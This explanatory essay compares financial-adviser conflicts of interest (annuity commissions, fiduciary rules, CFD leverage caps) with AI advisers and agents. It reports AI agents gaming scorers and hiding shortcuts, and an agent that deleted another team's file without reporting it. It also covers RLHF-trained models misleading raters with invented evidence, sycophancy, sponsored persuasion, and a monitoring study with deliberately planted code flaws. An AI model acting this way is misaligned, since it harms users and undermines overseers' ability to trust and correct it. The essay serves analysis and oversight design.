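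Incentives are easier to judge than advice because the overseer only has to check whether the adviser earns the same amount whichever option the client picks. If the amounts differ, the overseer still doesn't know how far to discount the advice, and people in the coin-jar experiment who knew about a conflict of interest discounted too little. Regulators have therefore tried to change how advisers are paid, or to forbid them from letting pay influence their advice. A flat fee gives the adviser little reason to steer the client, but also little reason to work hard.

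### Commissions on annuities

A variable annuity is a retirement product that American insurers sell through brokers. The buyer puts money into a selection of investment funds and later receives a lump sum or regular payments. The insurer pays the broker a commission. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2020) reports commissions ranging from 0 to over 10 percent of the buyer's money. On a $100,000 sale, a broker could earn about $3,000 from an annuity near the bottom of the range and about $8,000 from one near the top. Annuities with higher annual expenses tended to pay higher commissions, and the brokerage firms that sold the expensive ones received more complaints.

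To separate the broker's influence from the investor's, Egan and colleagues used the fact that the investor pays the expenses but the insurer pays the commission. Two annuities with the same costs, funds and guarantees should appeal equally to an investor, even if one pays the broker twice as much. If that one sells better, the broker is the likely reason. They fitted this equation to quarterly data on 2,099 annuities from 2005 to 2019:

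log of sales = α × annual expenses + γ × commission + effects of other features

Sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors' in one version of the study, and roughly four times as sensitive in a later version. In the earlier version, an extra percentage point of annual expenses was associated with about 15 percent lower sales, and an extra point of commission with 6.4 percent higher sales. These figures can't be compared directly because the investor pays the expenses every year, while the broker collects the commission once. Over 20 years, at a discount rate of 5 percent, one point a year costs the investor 12.46 percent of the original investment in today's money. Each point of lifetime cost is therefore associated with a drop in sales of 15 ÷ 12.46, or about 1.2 percent. Dividing 6.4 by 1.2 gives the ratio of about five.

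The multiple of four depends heavily on the assumptions used, and falls below two if investors hold the annuity for ten years and discount the future at 20 percent. Insurers also sell some annuities in several versions that differ only in expenses, commission and how long they lock up the money. Among these, an extra percentage point of lifetime cost lowered sales by 11.4 percent, while an extra point of commission raised them by 6 percent, so the investor's interest had the larger effect. This comparison best guards against hidden differences between products. Commissions raise sales in every version of the analysis, but how strongly they do so relative to the investor's interest is much less certain.

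### A rule that worked before it took effect

In February 2015 President Obama announced a plan to hold brokers to a fiduciary duty when they advised on retirement savings. The Department of Labor issued the final rule in April 2016. Brokers could still take commissions if they acknowledged the duty and their firms adopted policies to limit conflicts of interest. The department repeatedly delayed enforcement, and in March 2018 a federal appeals court vacated the rule.

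Sales of variable annuities fell anyway, before the final rule existed. They dropped 19 percent, from $32 billion in the first three months of 2015 to $26 billion in the same months of 2016. Sales of the most expensive quarter of products fell 52 percent, while sales of the cheapest quarter fell 9 percent. In a survey that the consultancy Deloitte published in March 2016, 78 percent of firms had already started planning or making changes. Sales did not recover after the court's decision.

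An extra percentage point of annual expenses was associated with 16 percent lower sales before the proposal and 47 percent lower sales afterwards. But Egan and colleagues found no change in how strongly sales responded to commissions. Among annuities of equal cost, brokers apparently went on selling more of whatever paid them more. Egan and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because the rule threatened brokers for selling bad products rather than for earning high commissions. The duty therefore restrained brokers where a regulator could easily catch them, but didn't remove their motive to sell whatever paid them more.

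The industry disputed the study. Moore (2020), in *Flawed Study Captures the Variable Annuity Industry's Attention*, objected that a prospectus states the maximum commission, that the brokerage firm keeps part of it, and that Moore knew of no annuity on the market that paid more than 8 percent. Egan and colleagues had checked some of their figures against sales agreements. Random errors in the figures would make commissions look less important than they are. But if insurers overstated commissions more for some kinds of annuity than for others, the study could either overstate or understate the importance of commissions.

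Moore also argued that sales of every type of annuity fell because compliance work distracted the insurers. This may explain part of the total decline, but it hardly explains why sales of expensive annuities fell so much further than sales of cheap ones. Moore attributes that gap to brokerage firms pulling many high-fee versions from sale as unsuitable, which a supporter of the rule would call a success. The annuity industry's trade association pointed to other causes, including the coronavirus pandemic, in InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* (2020), but the study's data end in 2019, before the pandemic.

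A more serious worry is that brokers stopped serving people with small savings. Egan and colleagues could not see investors' wealth, so they checked whether sales had shifted towards annuities with high minimum purchases, and found no sign of it. They estimate that the rule raised investors' risk-adjusted returns by up to 0.92 percentage points a year. By their estimates, the rule would have hurt investors as a group only if those who left the market gave up more than 17 percentage points of return a year.

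*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, reports a second test that doesn't depend on a single date. Courts in only some states already held brokers to a fiduciary duty, so the paper compares annuity sales in counties on either side of state borders. Investment advisers, who owed the duty everywhere, serve as a control. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, and total sales did not fall. A highly publicized national rule may have frightened firms more than an old doctrine that courts apply case by case. Both studies find that buyers got better products, which is decent evidence that a fiduciary duty works in this market.

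### Britain bans the commission

From December 31, 2012, Britain went further and barred advisers from taking commission on the investments they recommended to retail customers. Advisers had to agree a fee with the client instead. They also needed higher qualifications from the same date, so researchers can't easily separate the effects of the two changes.

A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales had fallen for products that used to pay high commissions and risen for those that had paid little or none. Product prices had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions. The quality of advice is harder to compare over time. In 2012 mystery shoppers visited banks and building societies 231 times. The advice was unsuitable in 11 percent of visits, and in another 15 percent the adviser had not gathered enough information to tell whether the advice was suitable.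 In 2017 the Financial Conduct Authority examined files from across the advice industry and judged 93 percent of the advice suitable. Advice probably improved, but the 2017 figure comes from firms' own files, and many banks had stopped advising ordinary customers by then.

Their departure points to the main drawback of the ban. Clients who would never notice a £1,500 commission inside a product may refuse to pay an adviser that amount directly. Advisers also turned towards wealthier clients. According to the government's Financial Advice Market Review of 2016, the share of firms asking for a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015. Some people who lost their adviser were presumably better off without a biased one, but nobody seems to have measured how many. In 2020, 8 percent of adults had taken regulated advice in the past year, up from 6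 percent in 2017. The regulator has since written rules for "targeted support" that let firms make ready-made suggestions to groups of similar customers.

An AI system could advise such people at almost no cost. But if the user doesn't pay, somebody else will, and that payment may act as a commission.

### Ratings in place of commissions

An AI system's training reward is the counterpart of an adviser's pay, and it often rises with human raters' approval. Approval is a much better target than commission as long as raters can tell good answers from bad ones.

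Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when raters can't easily tell whether an answer is correct. In one task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers noticed that people checking such programs usually tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests available. Students with programming experience then had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They approved 14.3 percentage points more programs from the trained model than from the original, although training had barely improved its accuracy. Their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. The trained model wrote less readable programs with fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and some wrong programs passed every test the students devised.

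In another task, people had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a question about a long passage. They approved 41 percent of a set of wrong answers before the model's training and 65 percent after it. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

These results may not hold up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, the effect did not appear. They still accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The original study therefore describes a plausible failure, but its numbers shouldn't be used to estimate how often that failure occurs.

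The evidence on flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is firmer. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people rating answers in Anthropic's data were more likely to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how such a bias among raters tilts the reward and then changes the model's behavior. The standard formula for this kind of training shows why a small bias can have a large effect:

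probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward ÷ β)

The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief 20 percent of the time and corrects it the rest of the time, and raters comparing the two answers pick the agreeable one 60 percent of the time. In the usual model of ratings, the agreeable answer's reward is then higher by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. After training, the model agrees 27 percent of the time if β is 1, 65 percent if β is 0.2, and 94 percent if β is 0.1.

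By the same arithmetic, if raters picked the correction 60 percent of the time, training with β at 0.2 would cut agreement to 3 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against assuming that training on ratings always increases flattery, because the effect depends on which way the comparisons are biased.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users too much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", to which the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. It had released the update after trials with users went well, even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

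A treasurer who hints at a preference for the swap may therefore get a recommendation to sign. The treasurer can test for this by asking in two separate sessions, once leaning towards signing and once towards refusing.

### Agents that fool the scorer

An AI agent that works unattended for hours can raise its score by taking a shortcut that the scorer doesn't catch, without having to please anyone. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat this way on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

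*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
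| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order at the top is uncertain, because the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Google has models near both ends of the ranking, so a buyer should look up the exact model rather than rely on the developer's name. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, which creates a conflict of interest similar to that of credit rating agencies. It has a written policy on this conflict.

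Training seems to be part of the cause. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an independent set of tests, 13 earlier models cheated in 0 to 13.9 percent of cases. The benchmark also compared two closely related models from the company DeepSeek. The one trained with more intensive reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, cheated substantially more on the same tasks.

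Rates also depend on the task. Britain's AI Security Institute looked for banned shortcuts in its tests of AI models' hacking skills. It treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. All five models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. An overseer should therefore not rely on an agent to report its own shortcuts.

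Developers can penalize only the cheating that the grader notices. In the Gemini 4 Argon accident, a penalty on written reasoning led the model to mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

### What the developer earns

A developer can also have its own reasons to bias the advice. It may sell advertising or take a fee when a user buys something, and it can make the model give the advice a sponsor wants with a single instruction.

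Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested how well an AI system can steer people toward sponsored products in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). About 2,000 people chose an e-book from a large catalog, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with an AI system. The researchers had randomly labeled a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Of the people using the search page, which gave sponsored books better placement, 22 percent chose one, compared with 61 percent of those using an AI system instructed to promote them. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, they were no better than the rest, so the AI system's persuasion almost certainly produced the difference. Most people did not notice the steering, and showing them a "Sponsored" label had no significant effect. People might resist more when choosing a mortgage, where the stakes are higher than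 with a free book.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues had 179 people use chatbots, some of which worked advertisements into their answers. People struggled to spot the advertisements and rated answers with unlabeled advertisements more highly. After learning about the advertisements, they called the practice manipulative. A developer that trained its model on users' ratings would have had no warning of the problem.

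In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a strict rule for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology, such as an app that learns which prompts make a customer trade. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. A firm whose app ranked trading ideas partly by the firm's revenue could have complied by dropping revenue from the ranking. The Commission doubted that disclosure would be enough, because such systems can interact with investors constantly and adapt to each one in ways that are hard to explain.

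Opponents defended disclosure. Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the proposal, argued that it abandoned the principle that informed investors can decide for themselves. Critics also said that the definition of the technology was so broad that it could cover a spreadsheet, and that firms might drop useful tools to avoid the cost of proving them harmless. The objection about breadth is stronger than the defense of disclosure. The experiments with coin jars and sponsored books suggest that people who learn of a conflict of interest often fail to protect themselves, but regulating a spreadsheet like a persuasive chatbot wastes effort.

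The Commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. American brokers and advisers still owe their clients older, more general duties, but an AI company that takes a fee for recommending a product such as a toaster usually owes no such duties.

### Contracts with gaps

Even if a regulator removed every payment from sponsors, the developer would still have to specify what the AI system should aim for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that no such specification can be complete. Economists have long said the same about contracts, because nobody can foresee every circumstance, writing down even the foreseeable ones costs too much, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter most.

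Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps with shared norms and law. An employer who hires someone to carry boxes across a room doesn't need to mention the vase in the way. The worker walks around it, knowing that the employer would object to knocking it over and that a court might agree. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers can't solve the problem just by writing better rewards, and need to give AI systems some equivalent of the norms that surround a contract.

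Today's language models are trained on a lot of text about vases, and most would mention a vase if asked. That seems to solve the problem of the robot and the vase, but not the problem of the agent that deleted the other team's file. A model may be able to predict that people will object to losing their files and still delete one if its training mostly rewarded finishing the task.

A model that can predict that people will object to losing their files may still delete one if its training mostly rewarded finishing the task.

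Economists also have advice for cases where the gaps can't be closed. Suppose an adviser divides ten hours between lowering the town's first-year payment, which the town can measure, and working out what happens if rates rise, which it can't. If the town pays a bonus for first-year savings, the adviser will spend all ten hours on the first job. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that a weaker bonus, or a plain salary, can then serve the client better. The nearest equivalent in training is a higher β. In the flattery example, training with the same biased raters raised agreement to 94 percent under strong optimization but only to 27 percent under gentle optimization. However, gentle training also teaches the model less of what the raters got right.

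### Whether an AI system can be loyal

The law fills the gaps in an agent's instructions with duties. A human agent, such as a broker or a lawyer, must act with care, stay within the client's instructions and be loyal. The duty of loyalty forbids the agent from taking secret payments from others, acting for the other side without consent, or using the client's confidential information for private gain.

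Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* that this body of law is a good guide to the problems AI agents pose, because they also have information their users lack and act with discretion on their behalf. But the usual remedies of incentive pay, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on systems that make opaque decisions at great speed and scale. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to assign liability for them.

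Under the traditional American rules, a computer program can't be an agent. It is a tool of whoever uses it, so any duty has to fall on a person or company. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that several companies usually share responsibility for an AI agent. One may develop the model, another build the agent and a third put it to work. If a bank pays the company that built the agent to favor the bank's swaps, the model's developer may not know.

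For an AI system, loyalty may mean nothing more than being well trained. A broker has private interests before meeting the client, such as paying a mortgage and advancing a career, and the duty of loyalty requires the broker to set them aside. An AI system's aims come from training, so it may have no private interests to set aside and no fear of a penalty to help enforce the duty.

But a system can serve the wrong party without gaining anything. In the vending machine experiment, Claude was supposed to make a profit for the business, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, favoring whoever was talking to it. We can describe that failure without deciding whether Claude wanted anything. It is more useful to ask whose interests the advice follows when interests conflict, which an overseer can test.

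The town could prepare 40 cases with known answers. In 20 of them, the best contract for the town is also the most profitable for the bank, and in the other 20 it isn't. A system that picks the right contract in 18 of the first 20 cases but only 9 of the second 20 is biased towards the bank. Some cases should also include a treasurer who confidently prefers the wrong contract. Flatterers and loyal advisers both agree with a client who is right, so these cases are needed to test whether the system will tell a client who is wrong, as a fiduciary must.

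Such a test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and a system might behave differently if it recognized the test. The threat of a lawsuit also influences a human adviser in situations nobody tested, but it affects an AI system only through the companies behind it, and only for faults they can find and correct. A duty of loyalty is therefore most useful for controlling payments, where it applies to a software company much as it does to a brokerage. The town can write the duty into the purchase contract: the supplier may take no money from banks or brokers, its fee may not depend on whether the town signs a swap, and it must tell the town if either changes.

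## Limiting what may be advised and requiring a checkable form

An AI supplier that takes no money from banks can still give the town bad advice. The town can sometimes protect itself without judging the reasoning, by limiting how much a mistake can cost or by accepting only answers that a simple procedure can verify. Financial regulators have tried both, and we know most about their limits on small investors' losses.

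### Capping what a small investor can lose

A contract for difference (CFD) pays the change in the price of an asset, such as a share or a currency, between when a customer opens the contract and when they close it. The customer deposits only part of the asset's value. With leverage of 20:1, a €5 deposit brings the same gains and losses as owning €100 of the asset. Some British firms offered 500:1. At that ratio, a €100 deposit brings the gains and losses on €50,000, so a price move of 0.2 percent can wipe out the deposit, and a trading cost of 0.02 percent takes a tenth of it.

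The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reported that 74 to 89 percent of retail accounts typically lost money on contracts for difference (CFDs). Average losses ranged from €1,600 to €29,000 per client, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA/FCA*. Some clients lost more than they had deposited. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2018) describes one British client who had put in £200,000 and was down £2.7 million after the Swiss franc jumped in 2015. British firms had been testing whether clients understood the product. Between 20 and 48 percent of clients failed, and the firms let them trade anyway after showing them a warning.

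In March 2018 ESMA (2018) announced limits on leverage, which took effect that August.

| Asset | Maximum leverage | Deposit for a €10,000 position |
|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | €333 |
| Other currency pairs, gold, major share indices | 20:1 | €500 |
| Other commodities and share indices | 10:1 | €1,000 |
| Individual shares | 5:1 | €2,000 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2:1 | €5,000 |

Firms also had to start closing a client's positions once the account fell to half the required deposit, and no client could lose more than the account held. ESMA banned bonuses for trading and made each firm publish the share of its clients who lost money. It also prohibited firms from selling retail investors binary options, which pay a fixed sum if, for example, gold is worth more at three o'clock than it was at eleven. ESMA considered these gambling and thought nobody needed them to reduce a risk.

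The regulator could set the leverage limits without judging individual trades. It based them on past price swings, so that one day's movement would seldom use up half the deposit.

### What the caps changed

Retail clients of British firms lost £268.4 million from August to October 2017. In the same months of 2018, with the caps in force, they lost £77.3 million less, a fall of 29 percent. The number of active clients fell by 72,783, or about 26 percent. These figures imply that the average loss per active client hardly changed, from about £960 to £930, so most of the saving came from people who stopped trading with these firms. Data on individual trades are consistent with this. When one firm lowered its leverage limits, its clients traded 28 percent less but lost about the same share of each pound traded.

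*European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1636 of 23 October 2018* (2018) points out that the two years are not fully comparable, because cryptocurrency prices were soaring in August 2017. Studies with a comparison group are more reliable. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2018) found that a 2010 cap on leverage in currency trading in the United States reduced trading volume by 23 percent and the losses of high-leverage traders by 40 percent.

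*The leverage substitution* (Pelster, 2022) compared customers of one trading platform who were subject to ESMA's leverage caps with customers elsewhere who were not. The capped customers took less risk overall and earned higher returns, but they also moved into cryptocurrencies and into shares that were about 7 percent more volatile. A position's volatility is the asset's volatility times the leverage, so an investor who went from 10:1 to 5:1 and picked shares 7 percent more volatile would still have cut the position's volatility by nearly half. The customers who had used the most leverage benefited least from the caps. They switched to riskier assets more than others did, and their returns did not improve.

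Customers could also move to offshore brokers, which don't report client numbers, so nobody knows how many did. If everyone who left the British firms had gone offshore and lost as much as before, about £70 million of the £77 million saving would disappear. Euromoney's *Europe's retail FX CFD ban 'ineffective' before being scrapped* quotes a compliance officer at one broker who thought the aim of protecting clients had "completely failed". Brokers told Euromoney that the share of clients who made or lost money had changed little. But they had an interest in saying so, and the caps were meant to make losses smaller, which they can do without making more people profitable. After surveys suggested that many Poles had opened accounts outside the EU, Poland responded by letting "experienced" clients trade at 100:1.

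Other customers gave up their protection by becoming "professional" clients. Finance Magnates reported that the broker Plus500 hoped to reclassify 12 percent of its clients, who brought in 75 percent of its revenue, and succeeded with 44 percent of that group. In July 2019 ESMA (2019) warned firms not to encourage either way of avoiding the rules.

Firms can also redesign the product to get around the rules. If a broker sells a CFD at 20:1 leverage on an index that moves five times as much as gold, the customer is in effect trading gold at 100:1. Britain's permanent rules therefore base the deposit on the exposure to gold itself, and the Financial Conduct Authority's final *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2019) extended them to options that work like CFDs. Eight years after the first caps, ESMA (2026) reminded firms that the national versions probably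 cover "perpetual futures" on cryptocurrencies. According to Lakeman, Alonso and colleagues, ESMA added in July 2026 that the ban on binary options can cover bets on prediction markets, even when the seller pays interest on the stake.

### Banning products, or approving them first

Norway restricted a much wider class of products in 2008. Banks had been lending households money to buy structured products, and *Popular and controversial banking products for households in Norway* (Almklov) reports that hardly any of those borrowers made a profit. *Bridging troubled waters* (Dunkley) describes guidelines from the financial regulator that, from March 1, in effect treated combinations of debt and derivatives as unsuitable for retail clients. The finance minister, Kristin Halvorsen, said that selling "complicated risk products" to the general public would in practice be illegal. Structured Retail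 Products, a trade publication, reports that the market had 24 providers and 250 products at its peak in 2006 and almost stopped in early 2008. However, Structured Retail Products (2019) counted 33 products worth about 524 million kroner in the last quarter of 2018, in figures that include private banking.

The sales figures don't show what Norwegian households bought instead, or whether they did better with it. A broad ban also keeps the product from the occasional buyer it would have suited.

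Eric Posner, a legal scholar, and Glen Weyl, an economist, proposed a more selective system in *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013). Under their proposal, an agency would have to approve each new financial product before anyone could sell it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. The agency would mainly ask whether people were more likely to use the product to hedge an existing risk or to speculate. An ordinary swap that turns a variable interest rate into a fixed one would probably pass. The triple-rate swap from the opening example should fail, because the town's rate is already fixed and the swap adds a risk.

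One objection is that the agency would need the expertise that buyers lack, and would have to predict how people will use a product that nobody has sold yet. Drug regulators can require a trial, but a trial of the triple-rate swap during three calm years would have shown it saving money. An advantage of Posner and Weyl's scheme is that one group of experts could decide for thousands of buyers, with the seller supplying the evidence. But the credit rating agencies also judged products for thousands of buyers, and they all underestimated the same risk.

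### Confining an AI system to affordable mistakes

An organization can limit the damage from an AI system's mistakes in much the same way. It can let an agent prepare payments but not send them, or give the agent an account holding only $500. It can also have the agent move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them.

The history of CFDs suggests two precautions. First, a limit should apply to the total of an agent's actions, not only to each one, because an agent can make a hundred small payments. ESMA's loss limit similarly applies to the whole account. Second, the limit should depend on what an action does rather than on its name, because an agent that may not use the delete command can still overwrite a file with a blank one.

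The treasurer can also cap the swap by insisting that the town's rate never exceed 5 percent. The town would then pay at most $200,000 a year more than it pays now. The bank will charge for this, probably by reducing the first-year saving, and the treasurer still won't know whether the price is fair. But the town can work out the worst case without a model of interest rates, and decide whether it could survive it.

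Strict limits make an AI system less useful, and it is hard to know in advance how strict to be. Overman and Bayati published a method in May 2026 that adjusts the strictness as it goes. It works like this:

1. The AI agent proposes several actions and gives each a score for usefulness. One of them must be a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
2. Several weaker overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score every action by their own standards.
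3. Each action receives a penalty, the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback.
4. The system takes the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ is the current level of caution.
5. Someone observes how much harm the action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system updates its caution: new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α). Here α is the rate of harm the overseer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments.

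Suppose the agent rates a thorough repair to a program at 0.9 and a minimal one, the fallback, at 0.3. Three overseers score the thorough repair 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 lower than the minimal one, so its penalty is 0.8. If λ is 0.5, the thorough repair scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the system chooses it. If λ is 1, it scores only 0.1, and the system makes the minimal repair.

With α at 5 percent and η at 0.3, each fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful action, which is why the rate of harm settles at about one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that

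average harm ≤ α + [(λ* − starting λ) ÷ η + 1] ÷ number of actions

where λ* is a level of caution at which the system always picks the fallback. If λ* is 3 and λ starts at 0, average harm can't exceed 8.7 percent over the first 300 actions, or 5.4 percent over 3,000. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets.

The proof assumes that the fallback is harmless and that the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it at least slightly. The overseers don't have to be good at spotting harm, but if they are poor at it, λ rises and the agent does less. The penalty counts differences in either direction, so an action that the overseers prefer to the fallback also loses points.

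Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three repairs for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each repair alongside a few random files from the project. The last column of the table, a comparison they did not make, estimates how many problems the system would have solved by choosing at random between the minimal and the most thorough repair, with the odds set to let through the same share of flaws.

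| Rule | Repairs with a planted flaw | Problems solved | Solved with a weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal repair | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough repair | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method hit its targets well, but it did better than the coin by only one to four problems out of 300. Its success apparently came mostly from the feedback on harm and little from the ten overseers. Still, someone would have to know how to weight the coin, whereas the method finds the right level automatically. In another test, the share of sabotaged repairs jumped from 20 to 80 percent partway through, and the rate of harm stayed within about 2 points of the target.

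The need for feedback seriously limits the method's use for advice. The researchers knew which repairs were flawed because they had asked for the flaws to be put in, but the treasurer may never learn whether the advice about the swap did harm. Overman and Bayati show that delays and random errors in the feedback do limited damage, but someone must eventually be able to recognize harm. They also warn that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. A town can tolerate choosing a bad printer one time in 20, but it can't tolerate a ruinous swap at that rate.

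### Contracts with only a few blanks

Requiring a standard form differs from other restrictions because it makes the advice easier to check. Before 2008, banks and their clients negotiated most swaps privately. In 2009 G20 leaders agreed that standard derivatives should pass through clearing houses, and the Dodd-Frank Act made this US law in 2010. Each side of a cleared trade has a contract with the clearing house instead of with the other side. The clearing house typically collects money every day from whichever side is losing, so it needs a daily price for every contract. By the late 2010s clearing houses handled about three-quarters of outstanding interest rate derivatives, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

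Governments mainly wanted to stop one bank's failure from bringing down others. But a standard contract also helps a buyer who can't value it, because only a few terms differ, such as the amount, the dates and the fixed rate. A treasurer can ask five banks to quote a rate for the same contract and take the lowest. With a cleared contract, Gibson Greetings could have compared the bank salesman's figures with the clearing house's.

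The law leaves a large gap here, because clearing houses don't accept contracts as unusual as the triple-rate swap, and businesses and towns that hedge their own risks can usually opt out of clearing. The town would therefore have to adopt the rule for itself and tell its AI system to recommend only standard contracts. A standard contract might fit the town's needs slightly less well, for example if the swap's payment dates don't match those of the town's bonds.

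### Payment rules as a computer program

Securities backed by loans are harder to standardize. Each has its own rules, known as a waterfall, for dividing the borrowers' payments among its slices. In April 2010 the SEC proposed that issuers publish the waterfall as a program in Python, a common programming language. An investor could then have entered a guess, such as 10 percent of borrowers defaulting, and seen what each slice would pay, without reading hundreds of pages. The investor would still have had to make a good guess. The rules the SEC adopted in August 2014 required data on individual loans for several types of security but did not require the program.

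Mayrell (2014), in *Too Complex to Perceive?*, argued that publishing a program would not be enough and could even add to the confusion. Investors already had a contract in legal English and a prospectus in plainer English, while software often determined the actual payments. Another official version could contradict the rest. Mayrell proposed making the payment software itself the binding contract, at least between sophisticated parties. Building contracts similarly refer to the architect's blueprints instead of describing every door in words.

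An investment fund called The DAO tried something close to this in 2016. It ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and its terms gave the code priority over any description of it. That June, someone exploited a mistake in the code to withdraw about $50 million in cryptocurrency. The fund's terms arguably allowed this, but most Ethereum users agreed to rewrite the record and return the money. Making the code binding settles what a contract does, but the parties can still find out too late that it doesn't do what they meant.

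### Proofs that a machine can check

The most demanding checkable form comes from mathematics. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes both a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. This check requires no insight into the proof and doesn't depend on who wrote it or why.

Anthropic has published four papers on lattice cryptography containing results that an internal Claude model found, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Lattice cryptography protects messages with problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and engineers are adopting it because they expect it to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.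 The proofs are machine-checked in Lean, so anyone with the files and a computer can run the check, even though very few people could follow the proofs themselves.

The kernel's check could not show what the results meant for anyone's security. The main theorem gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than expected. Whether that endangers the systems people use depends on how closely those systems resemble the problems in the theorem. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack does not break the two main US standards, though it expects the attack to improve.

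A correct proof can also be useless if it proves the wrong statement. Suppose the treasurer asks for a machine-checked proof that the town's saving from the swap is never less than zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. If the AI system uses natural numbers and defines the saving as the old cost minus the new cost, the theorem is true of every swap, including one that costs the town an extra $900,000 a year. The kernel would accept the proof, but the treasurer would not learn whether the swap could lose the town money.

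An overseer therefore needs someone competent to read the statement and every definition it uses, and to check that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. But most advice about policy, money or strategy can't be turned into a theorem. Lean can't prove that rates won't rise, for example, even though it can prove that the swap costs $2.3 million in a year if they rise by three points.

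### Training models to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write ordinary solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. They then rewarded a larger model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" prover and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" prover. The researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

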